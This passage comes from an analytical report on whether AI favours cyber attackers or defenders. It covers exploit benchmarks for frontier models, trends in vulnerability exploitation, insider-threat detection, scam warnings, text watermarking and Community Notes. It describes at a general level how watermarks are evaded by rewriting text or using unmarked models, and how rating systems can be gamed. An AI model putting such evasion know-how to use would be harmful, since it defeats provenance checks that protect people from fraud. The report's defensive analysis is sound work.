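*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* similarly objects that the result matters in practice only if companies invest in defense. If attackers invest and defenders don't, attackers gain. Shah and colleagues also warn that defensive institutions take time to adapt, so the second half of the curve may arrive years later for a rural hospital than for Google.

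The pattern also doesn't hold for every technology. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reports that Garfinkel and Dafoe found large differences between military technologies, and that some, such as missiles, probably favor the attacker.

### When publishing a flaw helps defenders

Defenders who find a flaw usually publish it eventually, and attackers can read what they publish. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) compare how much a piece of knowledge helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. They discuss the legal scholar Peter Swire's contrast between open-source software and military defenses. An army has little to gain from publishing a map of its land mines, because outsiders can't do much to improve the minefield. Swire argues that publishing source code helps defenders more than hackers,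 because software flaws are hard to keep secret anyway and public knowledge of them prompts programmers to fix them.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that whether publishing knowledge helps attackers or defenders more depends on what attackers would have learned anyway, whether defenders can turn the knowledge into a fix, and how easily that fix spreads. They think disclosing software flaws often favors defense, but they warn against assuming the same about AI research, where there may be no equivalent of a patch for a published method.

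Software does not always meet these conditions either, because attackers can exploit a published flaw before operators install the fix. This happened in early 2026, after an AI research agent called Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that let an attacker run commands without logging in. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of disclosure and five more groups within seven days. Some stole data. Although a defender's AI had found the flaw first, customers who hadn't installed the fix by the end of the week were still exposed.

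### Scarce or plentiful flaws

How much defenders gain by fixing some of a program's flaws depends heavily on how many flaws it has. If a program has ten flaws and defenders fix nine, an attacker who finds one of the ten at random has a 10% chance of finding the one that still works. If a program has 1,000 flaws and defenders fix 300, an attacker who finds ten at random almost certainly has at least one that works, because the chance that defenders have fixed all ten is about 0.3^10, or six in a million.

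The second group of defenders fixed a smaller share, but even if they had fixed 900 of the 1,000 flaws, an attacker with ten flaws would have a 65% chance that at least one still worked. They would have to fix 990 to cut that chance to about 10%. Defenders are therefore worse off when flaws are plentiful, both because fixing a large share of them takes more work and because attackers can collect several.

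Attackers and defenders look for software flaws in similar places, and increasingly with similar tools, so defenders are more likely to have fixed the flaws that attackers find than if both searched at random. The important number is the rediscovery rate, the chance that someone else independently finds a given flaw within a given time.

Two studies from 2017, before AI agents were involved, estimated how often a software flaw known to one party is found by another within a year. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation examined a private collection of more than 200 secret flaws and exploits, and estimated that outsiders found about 6% of the flaws within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined over 4,000 reported flaws in browsers and other popular software, and put the yearly rate at 15% to 20%. The gap isn't surprising, since people who keep flaws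 secret probably prefer ones that are hard for others to find.

AI seems to have raised the rediscovery rate. In experiments Groß described, the flaws found by Big Sleep and a specialized fuzzer in Chrome's JavaScript engine overlapped by about 60%, although this compares two tools on one program, not attackers with defenders. If defenders had fixed 60% of the flaws an attacker could find, a single flaw would still work 40% of the time, and an attacker with ten flaws would have at least one that worked more than 99% of the time. A high rediscovery rate therefore protects much less against someone with many exploits than against someone with one.

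Layers of protection help more, because an attacker has to get through each one. Taking over a computer through Chrome usually requires one flaw in the code that displays web pages and another that gets out of the sandbox. If an attacker has a 10% chance of knowing a usable flaw of each kind, and the two chances are independent, the chance of knowing both is 1%. AI may weaken this protection too, because Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both noticed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could combine several minor bugs into a serious exploit.

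Flaws are probably scarce in some programs and plentiful in others. Chrome's developers fixed a record number in 2026 and showed no sign of running out. In curl, which experts and several AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw. Defenders may be close to finding all the flaws in curl that current tools can detect. Few programs get that much attention, and medical scanner software almost certainly doesn't.

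### What leading models can do

Google tested Gemini 4 Carbon on finding, exploiting and patching software flaws. Kovacs reports that the model scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, which tests finding flaws. Google reports scores of 54.8% on ExploitGym, which tests exploiting them, and 71.0% on CWE-Bench, which tests patching them. Because these are different benchmarks, the lower score for exploits does not show that the model is better at defense than attack.

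But the scores have different achievable maximums. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that ExploitGym contains 898 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the Linux kernel and other programs. The model gets a description of each flaw and must exploit the flaw to run code of its own choosing. The benchmark's creators estimated that this is possible for only 60% to 70% of the flaws, so a score of 54.8% would be between 78% and 91% of the achievable maximum. However, the standard setup turns off some common protections, which makes the exploits easier than they would be on a real computer.

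Exploiting and patching software also differ in ways that a success rate doesn't measure. An attacker can see whether an exploit worked and can usually try again if it didn't. If a model succeeds 55% of the time and its attempts are independent, three attempts raise the chance of at least one success to 91%. Repeated attempts at a patch help much less unless someone can tell which one is correct, and a maintainer may not know that a patch is wrong until someone gets around it.

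None of Google's three scores compares how long attack and defense take under the same conditions. A fairer comparison would give two teams the same model, flaws and budget, then record how long one team took to write working exploits and the other to write correct patches.

Google's capability thresholds don't measure the balance between attack and defense either, because they are based only on how much a model helps attackers. A model could cross the cyber threshold while helping defenders even more. In late 2025, Google judged that Gemini 3 Pro was below the threshold. According to its safety report, the model scored zero on a benchmark that Epoch AI identifies as CyScenarioBench, which tests complete, multi-step attacks. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had completed 36.7% of its runs on that benchmark. The two models come from different companies, but the gap still shows how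 quickly a reassuring result can become outdated.

### Epoch AI's review of Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and described it as a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws. Epoch AI, a research group, checked this claim against all the public evidence it could find. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index and compared the model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

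The benchmarks mostly measure how well models write exploits, and only one of them, from Microsoft, is explicitly about defense. The seven months are therefore good evidence of progress in offense, but little evidence of whether defense is keeping pace.

There was no comparable benchmark for finding flaws in source code, because models already scored about as high as they could on the existing ones. Epoch AI looked instead at serious flaws disclosed by 21 notable organizations. The total was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The increase may reflect spending as well as Mythos's abilities, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models through Project Glasswing. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending. Epoch AI thinks Mythos is better at finding flaws mostly because it raises fewer false alarms and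 judges severity better.

If that is right, the new model gave attackers a big improvement in writing exploits and defenders a smaller one in sorting bug reports. But IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) says that Anthropic limited access to a few major technology companies through a program called Glasswing, so defenders got the capability first. On the earlier trend, leading models would have reached the same level around November 2026, which gives a rough idea of how long such a head start lasts.

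The British AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found that the model improved on earlier ones, especially in simulated attacks with many stages. According to Epoch AI, the model was the first to complete one of the institute's simulated networks, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Epoch AI concluded that if such capabilities became widely available, defenders would have to patch much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks.

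### Evidence from real attacks

In May 2026, Google reported a zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI, the first it had identified. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that a criminal group wrote a program to bypass two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for administering computers. The group planned to use the program on a large scale, but errors probably interfered. Google alerted the tool's developers, who released a patch. In *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, Google says only that its discovery "may have prevented" the attack.

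Google was highly confident that AI had helped because the code contained an invented severity score and was written like an example from a textbook. Those signs are better evidence that a model wrote the code than that it found the flaw. More careful criminals would delete them, so similar exploits probably preceded this one, the first that Google recognized.

Monthly vulnerability disclosures more than doubled during 2026, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 2026). Google recorded 141 exploited flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The number it rated high-risk rose from 28 to 75.

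Most of the growth in exploited flaws seems to have come from those that were already public. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, reports that the monthly average of exploited flaws rose from 10.5 to 18, while zero-days rose from 8 to 11. The rest, which attackers exploited only after a fix or description was available, rose from about 2.5 to 7 a month. Google suggests that attackers may be using AI to analyze patches, which fits its later discovery of a system that automatically turns patches into exploits. Zero-days jumped to 22 in August, but one month is too short to establish a trend.

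These figures cover only the attacks that Google's researchers saw or read about. Google Cloud acknowledges in an earlier report that its count may miss some zero-day exploitation. Better detection would also raise the totals, even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. According to CyberScoop, the agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This is an encouraging sign of what defenders could do, though many of the victims presumably hadn't followed such practice.

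### A steady share of a growing total

VulnCheck counted 100,222 flaws disclosed in 2026 by November 13. The website CVE.ICU counted 48,150 for all of 2025. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that attackers exploited about 1.4% of the flaws, a share that VulnCheck describes as stable.

If the number of flaws doubles from 50,000 to 100,000 and the exploited share stays at 1.4%, the number of exploited flaws doubles from 700 to 1,400. Defenders would also have to pick them out from twice as many harmless ones.

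The share has fallen over a longer period, from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026). The number of exploited flaws grew by 10% in that half-year, while disclosures grew by 45%. Garrity concluded that exploitation was not keeping up with discovery and that warnings about AI had been exaggerated, although he noted that attacks often come months after disclosure.

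The later figures are less comforting. Dividing VulnCheck's published totals by the length of each period gives these rough monthly rates, with CVE.ICU's figure for disclosures in 2025:

| Period | Flaws disclosed per month | Flaws newly listed as exploited per month | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4,000 | 74 | 1.8% |
| January to June 2026 | 5,900 | 83 | 1.4% |
| July to mid-November 2026 | 14,500 | 190 | 1.3% |

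The share barely changed between the first and second halves of 2026, but the number of exploited flaws per month more than doubled. If VulnCheck counted the same way throughout, exploitation began to keep up with discovery soon after Garrity's report. Some of the rise could come from better evidence gathering. The US government's much shorter list of exploited flaws also grew faster, with 324 additions by November 27, compared with 224 by the same date in 2025, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026).

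The percentage also compares two sets of flaws that only partly overlap, dividing those newly listed as exploited by those newly disclosed. VulnCheck (2026) added 884 flaws to its list of exploited flaws in 2025, but only 47.7% of them had CVE numbers from that year. Google counts more narrowly and gets 0.23% for 2026, about a sixth of VulnCheck's figure. VulnCheck's list draws on many outside sources, and a third of its additions in early 2026 were flaws in tools for managing websites, such as WordPress plugins.

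Disclosures can rise for reasons unrelated to security. More organizations can now issue CVE numbers, so the public scoreboard Zero Day Clock shows disclosed and exploited flaws separately rather than as a ratio. Linux's developers, for example, gained this right in 2024 and assigned numbers to thousands of routine bug fixes (Epoch AI, 2026). Forecasters cited in APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) attribute the 2026 rise in disclosures partly to such changes and partly to AI. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers thinks AI accounts for most of it.

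So far, attackers don't seem unusually drawn to flaws found with AI. Garrity checked 1,061 of these flaws against VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws and found 14, or 1.3%. Google found that half of the flaws it attributed to AI could let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google thinks this difference mostly reflects where researchers point their agents. Both analyses miss flaws whose finders didn't mention AI and flaws that cloud companies fixed without requesting a CVE number.

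### How much time defenders have

Among flaws that attackers exploit, the median time from publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. The hospital in the photo-library example needed 77 days to install its patch, so it would have finished six weeks before the median attack in 2025 but three days before it in 2026. Half of the flaws exploited in 2026 came under attack within 80 days.

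The fastest attacks did not become more common in the same period. VulnCheck found that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, about the same as in the first halves of 2024 and 2025. The share exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%. Up to June, AI may have mostly sped up attackers who used to take months.

Defenders can save time by ignoring most flaws. If only 1.4% will ever matter, a hospital that could predict which ones would have a manageable job. A June 2026 CISA directive requires federal agencies to prioritize this way. They must consider whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether attackers could automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. In the worst cases, an agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether someone has already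 broken in.

Prioritizing patches for the flaws attackers are most likely to exploit works best when attackers all use the same few exploits. This approach could become less reliable if AI makes it easier to write exploits for obscure programs. Attackers might then target flaws that were safe to ignore because exploiting them wasn't worth the time.

### A difficult transition or a lasting disadvantage

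Google's optimistic view is that software will go through a dangerous period and come out safer. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, Google Cloud's chief operating officer, deSouza (2026), expects developers to build AI bug-finding into how they write code, making it "more difficult to exploit than ever". Until then, there is a "critical window of risk" while defenders harden existing software and attackers search it with the same kind of tools.

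The simple model supports this view for programs like Chrome, whose developers can search new code before release, fix what they find and update nearly every copy. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* points out that once AI models approach the limit of what is possible in a field, defenders can no longer rely on having a better model than attackers. This may not matter for well-maintained software, because if the defenders' model finds every flaw, an equally good attacker has nothing left to find. Memory-safe languages would speed this up by preventing many flaws.

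In the pessimistic view, the dangerous period doesn't end for some. Developers keep writing new code, increasingly with AI, and may add flaws as fast as others remove them. Old devices stay in use without updates, so even a perfect bug-finding model would help only the people attacking them. Small organizations may never make the investment that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result requires. Attackers would then move from Google and Microsoft to hospitals and water companies, and average security could improve while the targets where attacks are most dangerous became easier to attack.

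Both views can be right about different software, and both predict a sharp rise in disclosed flaws in 2026, so that rise can't settle the question. Other measurements could:

| Measurement | Optimistic view predicts | Pessimistic view predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws found per $1,000 of searching in the current version of a program | Falls from year to year | Stays level, because new code brings new flaws |
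| Overlap between the finds of two independent teams | Rises toward 100% | Stays low |
| Share of small hospitals and utilities that install an urgent fix within a week | Rises | Hardly changes |
| Successful attacks on those organizations, and the damage they cause | Rise, then fall | Keep rising |

Google could publish the first of these for Chrome fairly easily, since it runs and pays for the searches. Each year's search would have to use both the newest model and an older one for the results to be comparable, because a better model could find flaws just as easily even if fewer remained. Measuring installation at small hospitals would be much harder, because someone would have to ask thousands of them or scan their networks with permission.

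## Detecting intrusions, scams and AI-generated content

A detection system recognizes an attack or a fake but doesn't fix the underlying weakness. A hospital that notices an intruder on its network still has the unpatched scanner that let the intruder in. But detection can help where nobody can install a patch, or where there is no software flaw to fix, as when an attacker logs in with a stolen password or talks someone into a bank transfer. Section 5.7 proposes detection for network intrusions, scams, misinformation and disease outbreaks.

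### Why most alarms are false

Attacks are rare compared with ordinary activity, so even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one event in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 99% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of harmless events. In a million events, it would flag 99 of the 100 attacks and 9,999 harmless events, so only about 1 in 100 alarms would be real. At ten minutes per alarm, staff would need almost 1,700 hours to check all 10,098.

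If d is the detection rate, f the false alarm rate and b the share of events that are attacks, the share of alarms that are real is:

d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

The table shows what happens to the same million events when the detector changes:

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
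| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 50% | 0.01% | 50 | 100 | 33% |

Cutting false alarms raises the share of alarms that are real attacks much more than catching every attack does, which barely changes it. This is probably why Shah and colleagues ask for fewer false positives in anomaly detection rather than a higher detection rate. A small security team may even be better off with the detector in the last row than the one in the first. The detector in the last row misses half of the attacks, but the team can check all 150 alarms, whereas it would probably start ignoring alarms if there were 10,098.

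### FACADE

Google has used a system called FACADE since 2018 to detect insider threats, which include employees who abuse their access and outsiders who have taken over an employee's account. Google says the system processes billions of events a day. Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Facade* that older methods raised too many false alarms at this scale. Studies of insider detection often report false alarm rates above 1%.

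Security teams also write rules that describe known attacks. Rules are precise, but they miss new methods, and so does a model trained only on past attacks. FACADE uses contrastive learning, which means that it learns to tell real examples from artificial ones. It needs no records of past attacks. In a hospital, the same method would work roughly like this:

1. The system takes a year of access logs, in which a nurse opens a patient's file and an accountant opens the payroll table. It assumes that these events are harmless.
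2. It creates artificial events by swapping the people, so that the accountant opens the patient's file and the nurse opens the payroll table. It labels these as suspicious. Google uses ten artificial events for each real one.
3. One neural network turns the description of a person into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the thing they opened. Training brings the two lists closer together for real events and pushes them apart for artificial ones.
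4. When a new event happens, the distance between its two lists is its suspicion score.

FACADE represents a person mainly by their colleagues, such as the people they meet and those who share their manager. It represents a document by who has opened it, not by its contents. It can therefore score new documents and new employees without retraining.

Some artificial events are perfectly normal, for instance if the system swaps two nurses from the same ward. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that, with enough data, these mistakes don't matter, because the model learns to rank events by a quantity called lift:

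lift = P(person and document together) / (P(person) × P(document))

Opening a document is suspicious when the lift is low, meaning that the document makes up a much smaller share of what people in that role open than of what all staff open. A document that hardly anyone opens isn't suspicious in itself. Suppose the payroll table accounts for 0.1% of everything that hospital staff open, but 2% of what accountants open and 0.001% of what nurses open. The lift is then 20 for an accountant and 0.01 for a nurse.

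To test FACADE, 15 Google employees spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their own work, such as designs for an unreleased device or the weights of AI models. Investigators matched 980 logged events to these simulated attacks. FACADE ranked the most suspicious of them in the top 0.0003% of all events. But to detect attacks on three of the four kinds of target, analysts would have needed to check one event in 10,000, or thousands a day at Google.

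Google therefore also ranks people by their past week of activity. The system first removes events that several people with similar jobs caused at about the same time, since these usually have an innocent explanation. It also groups each person's similar actions, so a web page that triggers hundreds of requests doesn't look like hundreds of suspicious acts. Analysts would have caught three or four of the 15 attackers by checking the ten highest-ranked people each day. Ten people are less than 0.01% of Google's workforce, and the published false alarm rate is based on that figure.

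That is a good result for a system meant to catch what other defenses miss, but 11 or 12 of the attackers would have escaped it. The test also assumed that analysts recognize every attacker they check. Fifteen attackers at once is presumably far more than usual, so in an ordinary week nearly all the checks would be of innocent people.

FACADE can't detect a theft that looks like the thief's normal work, such as a researcher copying files from their own project. It also doesn't cover accounts that belong to software or AI agents, which have no meetings or managers. This second gap is serious for a power company, where much of the important traffic is between machines.

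Intrusion detection has the clearest connection to severe harm of the kinds of detection in this section. An early alarm could let defenders stop an intruder before they reach a power company's controls. It could also help protect a dangerous AI model, and Shah and colleagues list monitoring for unusual access among their measures for securing model weights. But someone has to act on the alarm in time, because a company can't take back weights that a thief has already copied.

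Google has released FACADE's core code, so other organizations can build their own versions. Smaller organizations have an easier task in one respect, because they can tolerate a higher false alarm rate. A hospital with 2,000 staff that checks one person a day can accept a rate of 0.05%, five times Google's. But it has far less data from which to learn what normal work looks like, and it may not have an analyst to do the checking.

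### Scam warnings on phones

Google's Scam Detection for Android, introduced in 2024 and 2025, uses AI models to look for signs of fraud during a conversation, such as a caller who claims to be from a bank and wants an urgent transfer. If it finds a likely scam, it warns the user, who can hang up or block the sender. The models run on the phone, so Google doesn't receive the conversation. The version for calls is off by default, and it beeps so that the other person knows it is running.

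The software checks only calls and messages from people who aren't in the user's contacts. This protects privacy and also makes a larger share of alarms correct, because scams are much more common among calls from strangers. If one such call in 20 is a scam, a detector with the same 99% detection rate and 1% false alarm rate would be right in about five out of six alarms.

There is little evidence on how much money the warnings save. In October 2025, Google said that Android's combined scam defenses protected users from over 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month. It also cited a YouGov survey in which Android users were 58% more likely than iPhone users to report receiving no scam texts in the previous week. Neither figure measures the effect of Scam Detection alone, which is mainly useful for conversations that have already passed the spam filters. A better test would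 be to turn the feature on for a random half of willing users and compare how much money the two groups lose to scams.

Scam Detection doesn't work on landlines, iPhones or Android phones that can't run the models. The first version for calls worked only in English on Google's Pixel phones in the United States, though Google has since added other countries. A scammer can also ask the victim to continue on WhatsApp, which the feature doesn't check.

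Scams mostly cause everyday harm. Americans reported losing more than $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, but these losses were spread across a very large number of separate cases, none close to what Shah and colleagues mean by severe harm. The main exception is a call that tricks a power company's employee into revealing a password, which could be the first step of a much larger attack. Such a call may well go to a desk phone or help desk, where the scam-detection feature doesn't run.

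### How SynthID marks text

SynthID, which Shah and colleagues list as an anti-scam tool, adds a hidden mark to content as an AI model creates it. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the version for text.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing at random from the likely options. SynthID slightly changes how it chooses:

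1. It combines a secret key with the last few tokens to produce a random-looking number.
2. It uses this number to give every possible next token a series of scores, each either 0 or 1.
3. It draws several candidates, perhaps eight, according to the model's usual probabilities. A likely word may appear more than once.
4. The candidates compete in pairs. The one with the higher first score wins, and ties are random. The four winners then compete on their second score and the last two on their third. The final winner becomes the next token.

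A detector with the key can recalculate the scores for any text and average them, without needing the language model. The average should be about 0.5 for unmarked text and somewhat higher for marked text.

The watermark is hard to notice because the favored words change with the preceding text. It may favor "strong" over "solid" in one sentence and "solid" in the next. Dathathri and colleagues prove that when candidate words are compared in pairs, each word keeps its original probability on average.

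In a live test, Google compared about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked responses from its Gemini chatbot. The rate of positive feedback differed by 0.01 percentage points and the rate of negative feedback by 0.02, which could easily be chance. In a separate test on a smaller model, the watermark increased the time needed to write each token by 0.57%. These results show that a company can watermark text with little delay and without annoying its users, and Google put the system into Gemini. The researchers didn't test whether the watermark reduces fraud.

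### SynthID's present coverage

SynthID now covers images, video and audio as well as text. By May 2026, Google had marked over 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio, according to the news site PPC Land, and people had used the Gemini app's checking feature 50 million times. That is about one check for every 2,000 marked images and videos, so most people probably see AI-generated pictures without checking them.

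Checking content for SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark for AI-generated media, is getting easier. Gemini, Search and Chrome can look for the watermark, and Google is opening its detector for images, video and audio to everyone, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. The detector also recognizes files from partners, including OpenAI and NVIDIA, with Apple to follow. OpenAI began using SynthID for images in May 2026 and for audio in July, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

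Text watermarks have spread mainly because of the law. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to mark AI-generated content so that machines can detect it. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by marking text from its new Claude models worldwide. For text, OpenAI chose its own method, textGrain, over SynthID. It planned to mark eligible ChatGPT text in the EU but limited the detector to approved researchers and organizations. California's AI Transparency Act requires hidden labels in images, video and audio but not in text, according to CEPA, a policy institute.

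### Short texts, edited texts and unmarked models

A short text contains too few word choices for a reliable watermark test. Every's *Claude’s Text Watermark, Explained* (2026) illustrates Claude's watermark with a paragraph in which eight words could easily have been different. In the watermarked version, seven of the eight match the secret key, compared with four in ordinary text. But ordinary text would have at least seven matches about 3.5% of the time if each word has an even chance of matching. Chance would not realistically explain 70 matches out of 80.

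OpenAI's own tests also found that its text watermark is harder to detect in short passages. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the detector found the mark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, and about 95% of passages twice as long. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where a writer has less choice of words. According to InfoQ, detection becomes very weak below about 60 tokens, and a scam text message may have only 40.

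Editing is an even bigger problem, as the 17% in Rijo's headline shows. Anthropic says its mark will probably survive a light edit but not a full rewrite, according to The Next Web (2026). A scammer can get a full rewrite by pasting the text into another model. InfoQ describes a free tool for removing watermarks that attracted thousands of followers on the code-sharing site GitHub in less than a day.

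A scammer can also avoid the watermark completely by running an open-weight model without it. The absence of a watermark is therefore very weak evidence that a person wrote something, and OpenAI's public checking tool reports no conclusion when it finds none. Dathathri and colleagues also mention spoofing attacks, which could make a genuine human statement look AI-generated.

OpenAI set its detector to wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked passages. At that rate, a university checking 10,000 honest essays would wrongly flag about 100 of them. Brookings, a research institute, considers even 1% too high for many uses, including education and spam detection.

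SynthID is a poor scam detector because even a perfect detector would only show where a text came from, and honest shopkeepers may use Gemini to write to customers while scammers may write by hand. It can help someone judge whether a shocking photo is real. It does even less against severe harm, because a capable group forging an official's orders during a crisis would presumably choose a model that adds no watermark.

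### The rating model behind Community Notes

Shah and colleagues would counter misinformation by extending community notes from X to the entire internet. On X, volunteers write and rate the notes. X shows a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, since a simple majority vote would let the larger political side decide.

*Two Fault Lines* (2026) gives the formula that X uses to predict the rating that user u will give to note n:

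predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generous the user tends to be, f_u is the user's viewpoint, and f_n is how much the note appeals to that viewpoint. The remaining approval is i_n, the note's helpfulness. The model infers the viewpoints from the votes, as *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains, and is given no labels for who is on the left or right.

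Ratings run from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful). In an invented example, μ is 0.3, both users rate with average generosity, and their viewpoints are +1 and −1.

| Note | i_n | f_n | Predicted rating, first user | Predicted rating, second user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Helpful to both sides | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The first user likes the partisan note best, but the model attributes that approval to shared politics, so the note's helpfulness stays low. The main threshold for showing a note is an i_n of 0.40, which only the second note reaches. *Birdwatch* (2022), the original paper on the system, tested this approach with surveys and found it better than a method that ignored viewpoints at selecting notes that people with different political affiliations found helpful.

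The model also pulls i_n toward zero until a note has enough ratings, so that a few friends can't get one published, but this causes delays. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) examined 529,847 notes that met every main condition except the 0.40 threshold, and found that 33.7% had favorable enough ratings but too few of them. Lowering the requirement would publish more notes sooner but make manipulation easier. Coordinated groups can already fake agreement between opposing sides in the core model, according to *Gaming Consensus* (2026), though X has additional protections.

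### Effect, delay and AI-written notes

Community notes work fairly well once they appear. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) found that a note reduced later reposts by 46% on average, but reposts over a post's whole life by only about 12%. These figures suggest that roughly three quarters of the reposting happens before the note appears.

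Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2024) studied X as a whole in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* and found no significant reduction in engagement with misleading posts. The two results are compatible because many misleading posts never get a note and others get one too late.

AI could write notes faster. In *Supernotes*, De, Bakker and colleagues (2024) had a language model combine several proposed notes into one. In a test on 100 posts, people preferred the result to the best existing note about three quarters of the time. In July 2025, X began a pilot in which AI systems can propose notes, and people still rate them.

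This experiment measured which notes people preferred, not how soon those notes would have appeared on X. Faster writing may not help much, because so many notes are already waiting for ratings. Large numbers of AI-written notes could even lengthen the wait if the same volunteers have to rate them all. Extending notes to the entire internet would make the shortage of ratings worse, since most web pages have far fewer readers than a popular post on X.

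Community Notes mostly addresses everyday harm, such as a misleading claim about a politician. It could matter more in an emergency, for example if a false rumor led people to ignore an evacuation order. But a note would help little if it arrived after most of the reposts. Community Notes also works only on public posts. Shah and colleagues worry that AI could hold targeted conversations with many people at once without getting tired, and volunteers couldn't add notes to those conversations because they wouldn't see them.

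## Biological defenses

Shah and colleagues write that "defense is especially difficult" in biosecurity. They think biological research strongly favors attackers, though they are unsure how much AI adds to the danger. A Google DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that information AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon" (Chivers, 2026, *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*). Knowledge of software flaws also helps both attackers and defenders, but a software company can turn what it knows into protection much faster than a vaccine maker can.

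### Vaccines compared with software patches

Once a software patch exists, a company can copy it to a million computers for almost nothing. But a factory has to make every dose of a vaccine and a nurse has to give it, while the pathogen replicates on its own. Because nobody can reverse an injection the way operators can remove a bad patch, regulators want trials on thousands of people first.

Designing a COVID-19 vaccine took far less time than getting one approved. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna had designed its vaccine within days. The first vaccine to succeed in a large trial, from Pfizer and BioNTech, got emergency approval in Britain that December. Eleven months was a record, but by then the disease had killed about 1.5 million people by official counts. An AI system that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only a few days. AI could save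 much more time on a pathogen such as HIV, for which researchers have sought an effective vaccine for four decades.

CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, wants to cut the time it takes to develop a new vaccine to 100 days. If infections kept doubling every week, they would still grow about 20,000-fold in that time. Detecting a new pathogen early therefore helps mainly by letting people slow its spread while they wait for a vaccine.

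Some defenses work without anyone identifying the pathogen. Good masks, ventilation and air filters help against most airborne infections, much as a memory-safe language prevents buffer overflows that nobody has found yet. The biosecurity examples that Shah and colleagues list in Section 5.7 are all ways to notice and avoid infections. The list doesn't include these defenses or vaccines, perhaps because AI adds little to a stockpile of masks.

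### EPIWATCH

EPIWATCH scans news reports, social media and government documents for signs of outbreaks. The University of New South Wales in Sydney developed it, and researchers have used it to collect outbreak data since 2016. *Using Open-Source Intelligence to Detect Early Signals of COVID-19 in China* explains that people may discuss an illness online before health authorities announce it, especially in countries with censorship or poor disease reporting.

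EPIWATCH's software searches in many languages for reports of possible outbreaks, such as a local newspaper story about a dozen farm workers hospitalized with pneumonia, and uses AI to pick out the likely outbreaks. According to *Using open-source intelligence to identify early signals of COVID-19 in Indonesia*, staff review the reports by hand to check the main details and avoid counting the same outbreak twice.

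Honeyman, Gurdasani and colleagues (2025), in *Global Epidemiology of Outbreaks of Unknown Cause Identified by Open-Source Intelligence, 2020–2022*, used EPIWATCH to study 310 outbreaks of unknown cause. These are the outbreaks that matter most if someone releases a new pathogen. The researchers point out that no other global system tracks them, so the number EPIWATCH missed is unknown. All ten researchers are affiliated with the university that developed EPIWATCH.

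The COVID-19 studies looked for early signs of the disease after the outbreak was known. That is easier than raising the alarm at the time, because researchers know which symptoms and countries to search for. A better test would be to record every alarm as EPIWATCH raises it, then count how many signalled real outbreaks and measure how far ahead of the health authorities they came.

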